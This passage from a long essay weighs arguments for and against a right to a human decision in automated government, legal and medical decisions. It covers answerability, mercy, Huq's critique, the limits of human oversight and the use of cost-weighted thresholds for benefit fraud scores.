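Volokh answers that a judge's oath and sense of responsibility are only means to sound results. Others might say that people always choose the software's data, its design and where to use it. Tasioulas accepts this point as vitally important, but replies that these people answer to everyone the system affects for adopting it, while a judge answers to one person for one decision. The drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam could already hold a company responsible, but on Tasioulas's account they lacked a person who had considered their case and would defend the conclusion to them.

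As evidence that people care about answerability, Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even knowing that a human might make more errors. Dhami herself would prefer the algorithm. Her remark shows that some people want a human judge, but not how many do or how much accuracy they would give up. Tasioulas leaves open how answerability should be weighed against accuracy.

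He bases a general defence of a right to a human decision on answerability and two related values, explanation and reciprocity. By reciprocity he means that officials and citizens recognise each other as reasoning people who answer to the same law. In an interview in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he says these concerns would remain even if AI systems made better decisions, and describes Article 22 of the GDPR as a qualified form of the right.

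### Cases the rules did not foresee

The oldest argument for a human judge is that people who write rules cannot foresee every case, so a rule that is sensible in general will sometimes produce an injustice. Equity is the practice of departing from a rule to avoid such an injustice. *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution* defines mercy, in its narrowest sense, as withholding punishment that the offender deserves, which means departing from a rule even though it gives the just result.

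Re and Solow-Niederman call discretionary moral judgement of this sort "equitable justice" and contrast it with "codified justice", which applies standard rules uniformly. They predict that AI in the courts will encourage a shift towards codified justice. The same shift can happen without computers, because a judge bound by a rigid table has no more room for equity than a program does. The United States had mandatory sentencing guidelines from the 1980s until the Supreme Court made them optional in 2005, and Donohue describes how critics attacked them for removing human discretion.

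An obvious drawback of discretion is inconsistency. Tasioulas discusses a study of the American asylum system in which officials allocated applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation of this kind "noise" and treat it as a serious injustice. A program would at least give the same answer to the same application on different days.

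Tasioulas objects that a departure from a rule is noise only if there was no good reason for it. Judges who reliably notice real differences between cases will, and should, reach different results. He adds in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that some questions have several acceptable answers. A bail decision, for instance, involves the gravity of the charge, the risk that the accused will flee and the effect of detention on her dependants, and there may be no single correct way to balance them. Both points are sound, but neither justifies the gap of 83 percentage points between asylum judges. Differences between the applicants cannot plausibly explain a gap that large when judges receive cases at random. Equity justifies discretion only where judges use it for reasons they can state and others can check.

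Other critics object to mercy more strongly, arguing that if two people deserve the same punishment, sparing one is unfair to the other. Immanuel Kant thought that mercy towards offenders was nearly always a grave injustice, and he described equity as "a mute divinity that must not be heard". *Mercy in Context* quotes two modern critics, Jeffrie Murphy, who condemned mercy as "a vice" that came from sentimentality, and Dan Markel, who thought it betrayed both victim and offender.

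Tasioulas replies that mercy need not be arbitrary. Sentencing guidelines already treat repentance as a ground for leniency. This answers Kant, but a ground that fits into a guideline can also go into a program. To show that mercy needs a human, its defenders have to argue that it depends on something no rule can capture, and that is where the charge of unfairness is hardest to answer. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez take this position and argue that mercy can't be automated even in principle. A summary of a later lecture by Brennan-Marquez, UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, is more cautious and describes the merciful part of judgement as far harder to automate than the just part.

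The argument from equity is stronger, at least against simple systems. Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, so no other fact could affect a score, however important it was. Software that reads a whole file in ordinary language might detect such a fact. Designers could also program a system to pass unusual cases to an official, who would decide only those. But the system may fail to identify them. The person affected often knows exactly what is unusual about her case, which is a reason to let her ask for a human decision.

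### Two patients

These arguments are easier to compare on a single case. Two patients with the same illness ask for the same treatment. It would almost certainly do either of them more harm than good, so refusing it is correct. A doctor considers the first patient's file, decides against the treatment and tells her why. A program processes the second patient's file and sends her a letter with the same conclusion and reasons.

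Because both refusals are correct, the example removes any advantage from better decisions. The equity argument does not apply, since neither patient needed an exception, nor does the condemnation argument, since a medical refusal expresses no blame. Role-reversibility distinguishes the patients only slightly. The first patient's doctor could fall ill and face the same refusal, but so could whoever wrote the criteria that the program applied to the second patient.

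The remaining considerations are bearing the moral weight of the decision and being answerable for it. On Susienka's view, the second patient has suffered a loss because nobody understood what the refusal meant for her and took on that weight. On Tasioulas's view, she has been given reasons, but nobody answers for them. Yet Tasioulas distinguishes medicine from punishment. He suggests that accuracy may be all that matters in a cancer diagnosis, and that it makes little difference whether a doctor or a program provides it. A criminal sentence from a machine, however, seems to him to sacrifice something important. A refusal of treatment falls between the two. Predicting that the treatment would fail resembles making a diagnosis, but withholding the treatment, like punishment, is something one party does to another.

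Part of the difference between the two patients' experiences has nothing to do with who decided. The first patient had company and could ask questions, while the second got a letter. If a nurse sat down with the second patient, explained the program's reasons and stayed as long as the patient wanted, much of what seemed wrong would be gone. If nothing would then be missing, the patient needed a humane conversation but had no claim to a human decision.

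Something still seems to be missing when a program makes a decision about a patient's care and the nurse has not examined it. If the patient asks whether the nurse thinks it is right for her, the nurse can only honestly say that she doesn't know. A nurse who examines the decision, agrees with it and could change it if she disagreed has taken it on as her own, even though a program produced it. The argument from moral weight therefore seems to require a person who truly endorses the decision, and it matters less whether that person or a program reached it first.

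Susienka might resist this. She doubts that it is enough to let people review a system's output and override it, because she thinks reviewers under pressure to conform would rarely disagree. She also quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. These doubts are about what reviewers would do in practice, and they don't show that a nurse who examined the case properly would fail to bear its weight.

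### The hurried official

The comparison has so far assumed a conscientious doctor. Suppose instead that the first patient's doctor signs forty refusals in a morning and spends twenty seconds on this patient's case. The doctor understands nothing about the patient's life and, if asked for her reasons, would have to make them up afterwards, which is what Tasioulas objects to in software. The patient would then have a human decision with almost none of the benefits used to argue for one.

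Tasioulas takes his favourite example from Plato's *Laws*. A free citizen's doctor investigates the illness, listens to the patient and treats nobody without consent. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries on to the next patient. Tasioulas compares the slaves' doctor to a machine-learning system, but that doctor is human, and being human did not make him respect his patients.

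This is a serious problem for the case, because hurried officials are common. The Polish job centre clerks, for example, lacked the time to consider cases in detail. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a book chapter, discusses the scholar Chiao's argument that people should compare computers with existing practice, not with an ideal that nobody has achieved, and replies that one needs the ideal to know what would count as an improvement. Both can be right. Recognition may be the proper ideal, but people may lose none of it when a program replaces an official who paid them no attention.

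Susienka's best answer is that the hurried doctor has failed in a duty that a program never had. The patient can complain that the doctor did not give her case proper attention, and better staffing could fix that. Susienka also fears that automating decisions removes the incentive to hire and train people who could make them well. These are good reasons for a government to pay for slower decisions, but they do little for a patient whose hospital will not pay. A doctor's signature may even leave her worse off than an openly automated letter, because it suggests that somebody considered her case.

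### Who should hold the power

The arguments support different arrangements, but none supports giving the individual a veto. Neither patient could claim that respect for her requires the hospital to provide a harmful treatment because she objects to the refusal. Either could claim that a person should consider her case, but that claim concerns who decides and how, and leaves the result open.

Susienka is best read as arguing that doctors, judges and other officials have a duty to make the decision their own. If they have a duty to give each case proper attention, their employers have a duty to give them time for it, and an office that does not provide that time should not rely on its human decision-makers as a safeguard. Her concession about people who prefer an AI judge suggests that the person affected should be able to release the official from the duty.

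Answerability requires less. A named person who has examined the decision, can change it and will defend it to the patient would provide most of what Tasioulas wants, even if software wrote the first draft. Someone who only tells the patient the outcome would not provide this. Taylor's argument may not require human involvement in individual cases, provided that public officials control how the program sentences. Role-reversibility concerns who may judge, and it fits a jury better than an office.

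Equity requires an official who can override the rule. It also gives the individual a role, because she is often the only one who knows which relevant facts the rule missed. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for focusing on the professional who uses a system. Ji's central question is whether the person being judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. A right to present an overlooked fact to someone who can act on it would give her some of that room without letting her dictate the outcome.

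The arguments also differ on timing. An official can answer for a decision after it takes effect, and can often correct for an overlooked fact on appeal. But if respect requires someone to appreciate what a dismissal or a refusal will do to a person's life before imposing it, an appeal comes too late. Susienka's argument therefore supports holding back the decision until a person has considered the case.

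## The case against a right to a human decision

Requiring a person to consider a serious decision before it is made adds delay and expense, and that person may still get it wrong. Critics of a right to a human decision argue that other people often bear these burdens, and that improving the system would do more good than improving the right. Few of them want software to decide everything. Some want much stricter controls than current law provides, but would place them on the agency that runs a system instead of relying on an official to check each case.

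### Huq's four tests

The most systematic criticism comes from Huq, an American law professor. He limits it to decisions that governments make in large numbers based on a prediction, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime if released. In 2020, he thought machines could not settle ethical questions, so he left most trials to people. He based that exception on the state of the technology rather than on a principle, so this reason for keeping human judges weakens as the technology improves.

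Huq sees fewer differences between human and machine decisions than most people do. Machines can weigh far more variables and, on his reading of the research, usually make fewer mistakes. He also doubts that their decisions are harder to understand than those of officials. An engineer can change one fact in a file and rerun the program to see whether the result changes, while officials often cannot explain how they reached a conclusion, and nobody can inspect their thoughts.

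He then tests four possible grounds for the right. Accuracy would support it only if people were better at the task than machines, which he thinks they generally are not. He adds that American courts ask whether a procedure keeps mistakes across all cases to an acceptable level, and do not promise anyone a correct decision.

Another ground for the right is people's interest in taking part in decisions about themselves. Huq replies that a hearing can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger airs the claimant's failings and may dislike her. He mentions Woebot, an automated therapist that some users find easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged". But the risk of humiliation supports letting a claimant waive a hearing, not denying one to everybody. Huq also rejects the hope of mercy as a basis for the right, since nobody is entitled to mercy.

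The third ground concerns how the state behaves. The state may owe people reasons for its decisions, and a judgement about them as individuals. Huq observes that the police usually give no reasons for stops, and the Supreme Court usually gives none for refusing to hear appeals. In his view, the reasons for a program's decisions lie in the choices its designers made.

Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to discuss individual judgement. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue based on those odds, while a friend believes it because she walked past and saw it. Only the friend's belief depends on what the screen showed. If a court punished people on the odds alone, the threat of punishment would not deter them, since the odds would be the same whatever they did. Huq concludes that this matters little to the case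 for a right to a human decision, because deterrence is the state's concern and most government systems predict the future instead of establishing past facts.

This argument overlooks an innocent person's own interest in evidence that would have looked different had she been guilty. And when a system flags a benefit claim as fraudulent, its output is an accusation about what the claimant has already done, not a prediction, so Huq's own distinction counts against relying on the system alone.

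The last justification for the right that Huq considers is its effect on society. Requiring a human decision slows the state down, guards against blind trust in computers and might offset the power of the organisations that own them. Huq has some sympathy for these aims but thinks that audits and direct limits on concentrated power would serve them better. People under pressure from a government or an employer are badly placed to restrain it by exercising a right one case at a time. He accepts that human decisions can be a useful part of an institution's design, so a legislature could still require them without declaring a right.

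### The applicant the software got wrong

The hardest case for Huq's argument is one where a right to a human decision seems to be exactly what applicants need. He takes it from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check that gathered data from the web flagged her in error. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious employee looked into the result.

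Huq argues that if everyone in Taylor's position had a right to a human decision, reviewers would correct some mistakes and make others. He cites studies in which predictions became less accurate when officials overrode a risk score. He calls a procedural step that does more harm than good "undue process", a phrase he borrows from another legal scholar.

Huq also considers a cheaper version of the right, in which only people who narrowly missed the threshold could ask for a review. He expects undeserving applicants, whom he calls "Elizabeth Taylors", to ask as readily as deserving ones like Catherine Taylor, and the reviewer would have no reliable way to tell true stories from false ones. This version has another weakness, which Huq does not discuss. One false record can push an honest applicant far past the threshold, so a review limited to near misses might have excluded Catherine Taylor.

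Two of Huq's other arguments concern the facts an applicant might bring. If the law lists the facts that count, a new one outside the list makes no difference. If the software ignores a fact that should count, the agency ought to correct the software for everybody, and correcting decisions one by one may delay that. The first argument does not apply to Taylor's problem, which was a false entry under a heading that did count. The second depends on the agency learning of the fault. It could learn from complaints, and Huq concedes that individual reviews may help to diagnose wider problems.

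Huq's reply to Taylor is that a mistake does not by itself show that anyone has wronged her. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, not on certainty, and so accept that they will convict some innocent people. Huq asks whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, not whether it was wrong about her.

Defenders of the right can accept that every system makes mistakes and still reject this answer, because tolerating unnoticed errors is different from refusing to look at one that somebody has pointed out. A low average error rate is a good reason to adopt a system, but Taylor is asking for someone to check a record, not for the agency to abandon the system. Huq could reply that American law is ungenerous here, since the Supreme Court has left open whether a convicted prisoner has a constitutional right to relief simply because she is innocent. But that is at least as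 good a reason to criticise the court as to follow it.

### One flat, two applicants

A stronger reason for caution is that correcting one person's result can harm somebody else. Suppose a city has ten flats to let, and software ranks the applicants by need. Eight of its top ten are among the ten neediest people, but the other two are not, so two needier people miss out. The woman in eleventh place vetoes her ranking, and an official then assesses her by hand and puts her tenth. The man who was tenth now gets no flat, and nobody told him about the review or asked for his side.

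Whether the swap helps depends on both applicants. If the software wrongly left her out and wrongly put him in, the official has corrected a mistake. If both belong in the top ten, one deserving applicant has replaced another, and eight flats still go to the neediest. If he belongs there and she does not, the number falls to seven.

If the tenth applicant has the same 80 per cent chance of belonging in the top ten as the group as a whole, successful vetoes improve the allocation, on average, only when more than 80 per cent of the people who win them belong there too. The threshold may be lower in practice, because a ranking is likely to be least reliable near the cut-off. If the tenth applicant had only an even chance of belonging there, an official who was right about six winners in every ten would still improve the allocation.

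The city could reduce the harm by telling the man about the challenge and comparing the two files. It could also reserve a flat for people who win reviews, though this would only spread the loss across everyone else in the queue. Neither measure eliminates the man's loss, and an official who sees only the woman's distress may not think of him.

The example has limits, because correcting a mistaken dismissal or closed account does not usually take anything from another applicant. Huq argues that an undeserving welfare recipient gets money that a needier person could have had. This is true of a fund with a fixed budget. But where the law entitles everyone who qualifies to a payment, taxpayers bear the cost of a wrong award rather than other claimants.

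In a queue, it also matters who uses the veto. Huq expects wealth, social class and access to information to be better predictors of who asks for a review than the merits of the case. The woman in eleventh place may have had an adviser who knew which facts to stress, while the man in tenth place may have had nobody to help him make the same challenge. Even if everyone has the right on paper, flats could then go to people who argue well instead of people who need them.

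Defenders can answer that this is an objection to reviewing decisions only on request. An agency could review every refusal automatically, as some American states do by requiring a clinician to make any decision to deny treatment. That removes the advantage confident people have, at least at the first stage, but it costs far more than reviewing only the few refusals that people complain about.

### A right to a better decision

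Huq proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. He calls the idea tentative and leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would require of it. He also accepts that many government systems in use in 2020 were highly flawed, so much existing practice would have violated the right he proposes.

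Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, argues more broadly in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that governments should use whichever decision-maker does better, human or machine. He thinks evidence that a machine does better is a good initial reason to reject a right to a worse human decision. He also doubts that the public will keep preferring human decision-makers. Some claimants wait years for an official to decide their case, while eBay's automated system for settling disputes works so well that customers who use it are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. He suggests that people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision.

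The comparison with eBay is weak evidence about serious decisions. A buyer who dislikes the result loses the price of a purchase and can shop elsewhere, but a benefit claimant cannot apply to another government. The larger problem is the meaning of "better". If it means fewer mistakes, claimants who want someone to answer for the decision will say that Coglianese has left out what they asked for. If it includes answerability, a human decision may be better even when it is less accurate, and the two rights no longer conflict.

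Either version would also be hard to enforce in practice. Taylor could have proved that a record about her was false, but to prove that a system was badly calibrated, she would have needed its results for thousands of other people and an expert to analyse them.

### Sentencing and parole

Some philosophers extend the argument to criminal sentences, where the intuition in favour of a human decision is strongest. Thomsen (2020) argues in *Iudicium ex Machinae* that a properly designed program would come closer to the just sentence than judges do, and that courts have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest. Other things being equal, they should therefore use the program.

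One standard objection to letting a program decide sentences is that every case is unique. Thomsen answers that most of what makes a case unique, such as the offender's hair colour, has no bearing on the sentence. A theory of just punishment identifies the features that matter, and a program can include them. Another objection is that sentencing involves a delicate weighing of many factors. He thinks this favours the program, because people weigh many factors badly, fall back on mental shortcuts and invent justifications later. On privacy, he argues that the program would need no information that a judge does not already need. He also dismisses the usual complaints about opacity and bias.

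However, Thomsen concedes that a system that learned from past sentences would copy an injustice, because he thinks courts have long punished people too harshly. People would have to write the rules, starting from a theory of just punishment. Since philosophers disagree about the theory, he proposes choosing the sentence with the highest expected moral value, which takes account of how likely each theory is to be right, though a defendant could fairly ask who decides those probabilities.

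His program would also leave much to people. Prosecutors would still choose the charge, and a judge would still decide whether there were mitigating circumstances, often the most contested judgement in the case, and enter the answer. His claim also holds only "other things being equal", so it doesn't rule out the losses that Susienka and Tasioulas say a defendant suffers when no judge takes on the decision. Thomsen himself concludes that, because of penal populism (the political appeal of harsher punishment), governments might misuse such a program so badly that they ought not to try it.

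Bracanović (2025), in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, starts from the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer's principle that similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. He imagines Mr Blue, who is serving a sentence for armed robbery and is refused parole on an algorithm's recommendation. Mr Blue's lawyers argue that his extra years in prison are certain, while the harm he might do if released is only possible. They compare him to a would-be military pilot whose weight recruiters estimate from the traits of similar people, even though they could have weighed him.

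Bracanović concludes that Singer's principle nevertheless supports such algorithms. He draws on Chiao's argument that the law must also reach accurate results and treat cases consistently. Equal consideration extends beyond Mr Blue to the people he might rob and the harmless prisoners whom a less accurate parole board would keep in prison. If a better prediction protects them, his wish for an individual assessment has to be weighed against their interests.

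The pilot comparison shows that the objection to statistics is strong when someone could measure or check the relevant facts directly, and weak when no one could. Nobody can measure future conduct, so a human parole board would have to generalise too, as Donohue says judges do. Catherine Taylor's case was like the pilot's, because someone could have checked the facts about her directly, and the background check was a poor substitute for doing so.

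### The trap of adding a person

Lawmakers often try to avoid choosing between people and machines by combining them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how this goes wrong. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed the tasks that people do better and those that machines do better. Engineers later nicknamed such lists "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at, machines are better at". The lists are partly right, since machines are consistent and fast, while people can improvise and notice context. But lawmakers fall into what the paper calls the MABA-MABA trap when they add a person to supply what a machine lacks and assume that the pair will have the strengths of both.

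Pairing a human reviewer with an automated system may combine the weaknesses of both. A biased reviewer can undo the system's consistency, and the system's speed can leave the reviewer no time to consider context. People also lose skills they no longer practise, so a caseworker who has approved automated scores for five years may be worse at assessing a file than when she started.

People can be in control of an automated system without knowing enough to use that control well. Crootof and colleagues take their clearest examples of this from engineering. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The staff acted on what they could see and uncovered the core, which partly melted. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at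 first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found that the automated flight-control system had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, which left the pilots' training materials without adequate information. An official who has to accept or reject a risk score without seeing the records behind it has the same problem.

None of this shows that the human reviewer should be removed. Crootof and colleagues take no side on which decisions to delegate. They argue that lawmakers should regulate the whole system, including its interface, training and staffing, and should say what the person is for. Correcting mistakes is only one of the nine possible roles they list. Others include taking over in an emergency, explaining the decision, protecting the dignity of those affected, accepting liability and slowing the process down. Defenders of the right can therefore answer Huq's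 concern with the total number of errors by pointing out that a reviewer who leaves that number unchanged might still do one of the other jobs. But a person whose job is to explain decisions needs access to the reasons, and one whose job is to accept liability needs real control, or she is only a scapegoat.

Even careless human involvement can be better than none. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and if nobody replied, it began to take their tax refunds and wages. An audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a human reviewer was involved. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly what the reviewers added. The agency also needed more than reviewers, because 44 per cent is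 still a high error rate.

### Oversight as an excuse

A system as bad as MIDAS raises the question of why an agency was using it at all. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that oversight rules discourage people from asking that question. He examined 41 laws, court rulings and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed an official's discretion to depart from the software's advice, and seven required human involvement to be meaningful.

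He finds two flaws in them. The first is that they assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, which most people can't. An agency typically buys a system because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging a prediction, especially one without a clear explanation, can be harder than making one.

The second flaw is that promising human oversight makes a bad system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It then upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because judges have no reason to look at a score that may never change a sentence, and if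 it may change one, the court still has to address its doubts about the tool.

Oversight also shifts blame to lower-ranking staff. When Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" by his officers. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The people who bought the system and chose to keep using it had more power to prevent the arrest than the detective did.

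Green would make the agency justify a system before using it. It would first have to show that the use is acceptable, since he thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, should be banned. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests. The agency can rely mostly on software when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, but people should decide alone when it needs a lot and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases people should decide by default, and the agency should add software only if experiments show that it helps them.

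If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would have to test that too, first with volunteers in a laboratory and then with the officials who would do the job. It would publish the results and need democratic approval to proceed. Green bases this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology. Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check met some of these requirements.

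Defenders of human decisions can accept nearly all of this. Green agrees with them about decisions that call for discretion, and his tests would expose reviewers who have no time to review. But his complaint about false reassurance also applies to his own proposal, because a council's approval can make a bad system look safe. Testing a system in advance reduces the number of people it gets wrong, but even one that passes every test will make some mistakes, and the people affected need a way to contest them.

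In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl tries to meet both needs. He examines the purposes that lawmakers have given the right in Article 22, from accurate decisions to the protection of dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He proposes more human involvement before, after and above the loop, with new ways for people to shape automated decisions and contest them. His criticism is of a right that guarantees a person at one point in the process, so it gives little support to removing people altogether. A good appeal would count as involvement after the loop.

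Others see no need for a new right, because existing law already requires fair procedures. Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review, describes American due process as pragmatic and very flexible about how much explanation each kind of decision needs. On that view, courts could apply the old rules to new software as cases arise. But people can't challenge a decision they don't know about, and Green notes that they often receive no notice. Michigan agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud only after a class action, by which time people had already lost wages and tax refunds to the system.

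## What it means to take an outcome seriously

People who want a human to decide often argue that an official appreciates what a decision will do to someone and that a computer cannot. "Appreciating" here covers four different abilities. An official deciding whether to stop a family's benefit on suspicion of fraud can judge how bad it would be to stop payments to an honest family. She can also notice that a mistake would hurt this family more than most, care about that, and show the family that she cares. A person can have some of these abilities without the others, and the same may be true of software. For example, an official might feel for every claimant but never ask whether they could still pay the rent.

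### Pricing a mistake

Suppose a system gives the family's claim a score of 0.95, meaning that it puts the probability of fraud at 95 per cent. The office can stop the payments or continue them. Let C1 be the harm of stopping payments to an honest family, and C2 the harm of continuing to pay a fraudulent claim. If p is the probability of fraud, stopping does harm C1 with probability 1 − p, and continuing does harm C2 with probability p. Stopping therefore has the lower expected harm when

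(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), so the office should stop the payments only when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for any choice between acting and holding back in which one mistake is worse than the other.

If the office thinks that wrongly stopping a benefit is nine times as bad as wrongly paying it, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. A score of 0.95 is above that, so the payments stop. But suppose this family is behind with the rent and would lose its home without the benefit. If the office now thinks that wrongly stopping the payments is 50 times as bad as wrongly continuing them, the threshold rises to 50/51, or about 0.98, and the payments continue.

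| Family | C1 | C2 | Threshold | Expected harm of stopping | Expected harm of continuing | Decision at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Stop |
| Would lose its home | 50 | 1 | 0.98 | 2.50 | 0.95 | Continue |

The score is 0.95 in both rows, and the decision changed because somebody judged the harm differently. That judgement doesn't have to be precise, because at that score the decision changes once C1 is more than 19 times C2. Two officials who put the loss of a home at 30 and at 80 would still make the same decision.

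The seriousness of a harm should affect how much evidence an official requires before acting, but it can easily affect her estimate of how likely something is instead. An official who pities the family may persuade herself that the evidence of fraud is weak, when she really thinks it is strong but not strong enough to risk an eviction. Yamin and colleagues found a similar fault in small language models, which changed their estimates of how likely an event was once they were told the consequences of a mistake.

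How well the rule works depends on how accurate the score is. About a third of the DWP's housing benefit flags were right, so stopping someone's money on the flag alone would make sense only if wrongly stopping a benefit were less than half as bad as wrongly paying it. The department used the flags to choose claims for review, which does less harm to an honest claimant and so needs less evidence. A conscientious official would also look for an option that the rule leaves out, such as asking for a bank statement while the payments continue.

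Less obviously, C1 counts the loss of the home only if the family is honest, but the children lose their home even if a parent did commit fraud. An office that cares about this can subtract the harm to the children from C2, since it offsets the benefit of catching the fraud. If that harm is greater than the harm of continuing to pay, no score is high enough to justify stopping payments.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people often involve conflicting values with no common measure. That may be true of a home and a sum of public money, but an office still has to decide whether to stop the payments. If it stops them at 0.95, it acts as though losing the home were less than 19 times as bad as a wrongful payment, whether or not anyone made that comparison. An office that rejects any such comparison can forbid stopping a benefit when a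 child would become homeless, which amounts to setting the threshold at 1 in those cases.

### Who set the price

Software can apply this rule without error, but somebody has to supply C1 and C2. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), builds a theory of decision-making on this division of labour. There, prediction means using known information to estimate something unknown, and judgement means working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation that might arise.

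Their example is a bank that can't tell whether a card payment is fraudulent. If the bank were certain, it would approve an honest payment and refuse a fraudulent one. When it is uncertain, it also has to work out how much it loses by turning away a good customer and how much by letting a thief spend. A program that puts the probability of fraud at 5 per cent doesn't estimate either loss. Similarly, a scan-reading program might report a one-in-three chance that a lump in the liver is malignant, but a doctor would still have to decide whether that justifies a biopsy.

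Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only humans could judge in this sense, because software had no way of working out what people value, except through crude experiments in closed settings. That assumption doesn't require a human decision in every case. A minister could judge once how bad a wrongful stoppage is, and a programmer could apply that judgement to a million claims. Agrawal and colleagues left open whether the radiologist or somebody later in the process should judge.

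Every automated threshold therefore contains a human judgement of harm, even if nobody made it deliberately. Under the same rule, a threshold of T implies that C1 is T/(1 − T) times C2. A programmer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 has treated the two mistakes as equally bad. A manager who adjusts it until the number of flags suits the number of investigators has weighted the harm of wrongful suspicion according to staffing. A claimant's adviser could reasonably ask the office what ratio its threshold implies and who approved it.

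Language models make this harder to find out, because they can go straight from a file to a recommendation without anyone stating the possible harm. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) asked two chatbots whether the Third Amendment to the US Constitution would stop a state governor from moving into a private house. The amendment bars the quartering of soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. ChatGPT read "soldier" literally and said it wouldn't stop the governor, while Claude looked to the amendment's purpose and said it would. Coan and Surden also had the chatbots decide real Supreme Court cases, and both consistently changed their answers when given standard counterarguments. The researchers conclude that AI doesn't remove value judgements from a decision but moves them elsewhere, for example into the choice of system and the wording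 of the question, which they call the "law of conservation of judgment".

The weight a model gives to losses can also depend on what else is in the prompt. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), researchers offered lotteries to two language models, ChatGPT and Qwen, after showing them a scientific abstract about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. ChatGPT accepted about twice as many lotteries after an abstract that reported no significant loss aversion as after one that reported more of it. For Qwen, the difference was only 9 per cent. Lotteries are very different from benefit claims, but an office that lets a model weigh the harm would need to check whether, say, a memo about fraud losses in the same file changes the result.

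### Noticing that this case is worse

The office could put C1 at 50 only because somebody knew about the home. None of the inputs to Amsterdam's Smart Check recorded whether an applicant was about to be evicted. Solove and Matsumi regard this kind of omission as a general weakness of automated decisions. To turn a life into data, an organisation strips out whatever the software can't process, often leaving "the brute facts of what we do without the reasons". Smart Check, for instance, counted the addresses on an applicant's file. A woman who had moved three times to escape a violent partner would have had the same count as someone who had moved three times to avoid creditors.

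An office can deal with a known gap by adding a question to the form, such as whether the applicant has received an eviction notice. It would have to check the answers, since everyone would have a reason to tick the box, but software could then use a higher C1 for families facing eviction. The difficult cases are those nobody thought to ask about. In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) reserve the word "judgement" for decisions whose objective nobody can describe in code. They also show that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. An agency might therefore decide not to ask about eviction, because asking costs money, even though it knows that some families will lose their homes.

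The complaint that software works only from coded variables was true of Smart Check and most systems like it, but language models have weakened it considerably. A language model can read a letter in which a mother explains that the landlord has given her until Friday, that her son has just started at a special school nearby, and that the undeclared income was a loan from her sister. No programmer had to foresee any of those facts. Offices no longer have to reduce such a letter to a category before software can use it, though Solove and Matsumi's point about lost texture still applies to those that do.

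A model will still miss some things. Its input can include a letter from the mother only if she wrote one, and people in serious trouble often don't. A caseworker who visits the flat may see packed boxes in the hall. She may also find it odd that a file about a family with three children contains nothing about where they would go.

Yamin and colleagues tested something close to this last ability. They gave small language models short case histories and asked for a decision, sometimes leaving out the cost of one or both possible errors. One case concerned a 27-year-old student who had failed every course and might drop out. In the full version, unnecessary support cost 100 and a missed dropout cost 1,000, so the model should have recommended support if the probability of dropout was above about 9 per cent. In another version, the researchers replaced the cost of unnecessary support with an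 irrelevant sentence of the same length about how long the support would take. The right response to that version was to estimate the probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide.

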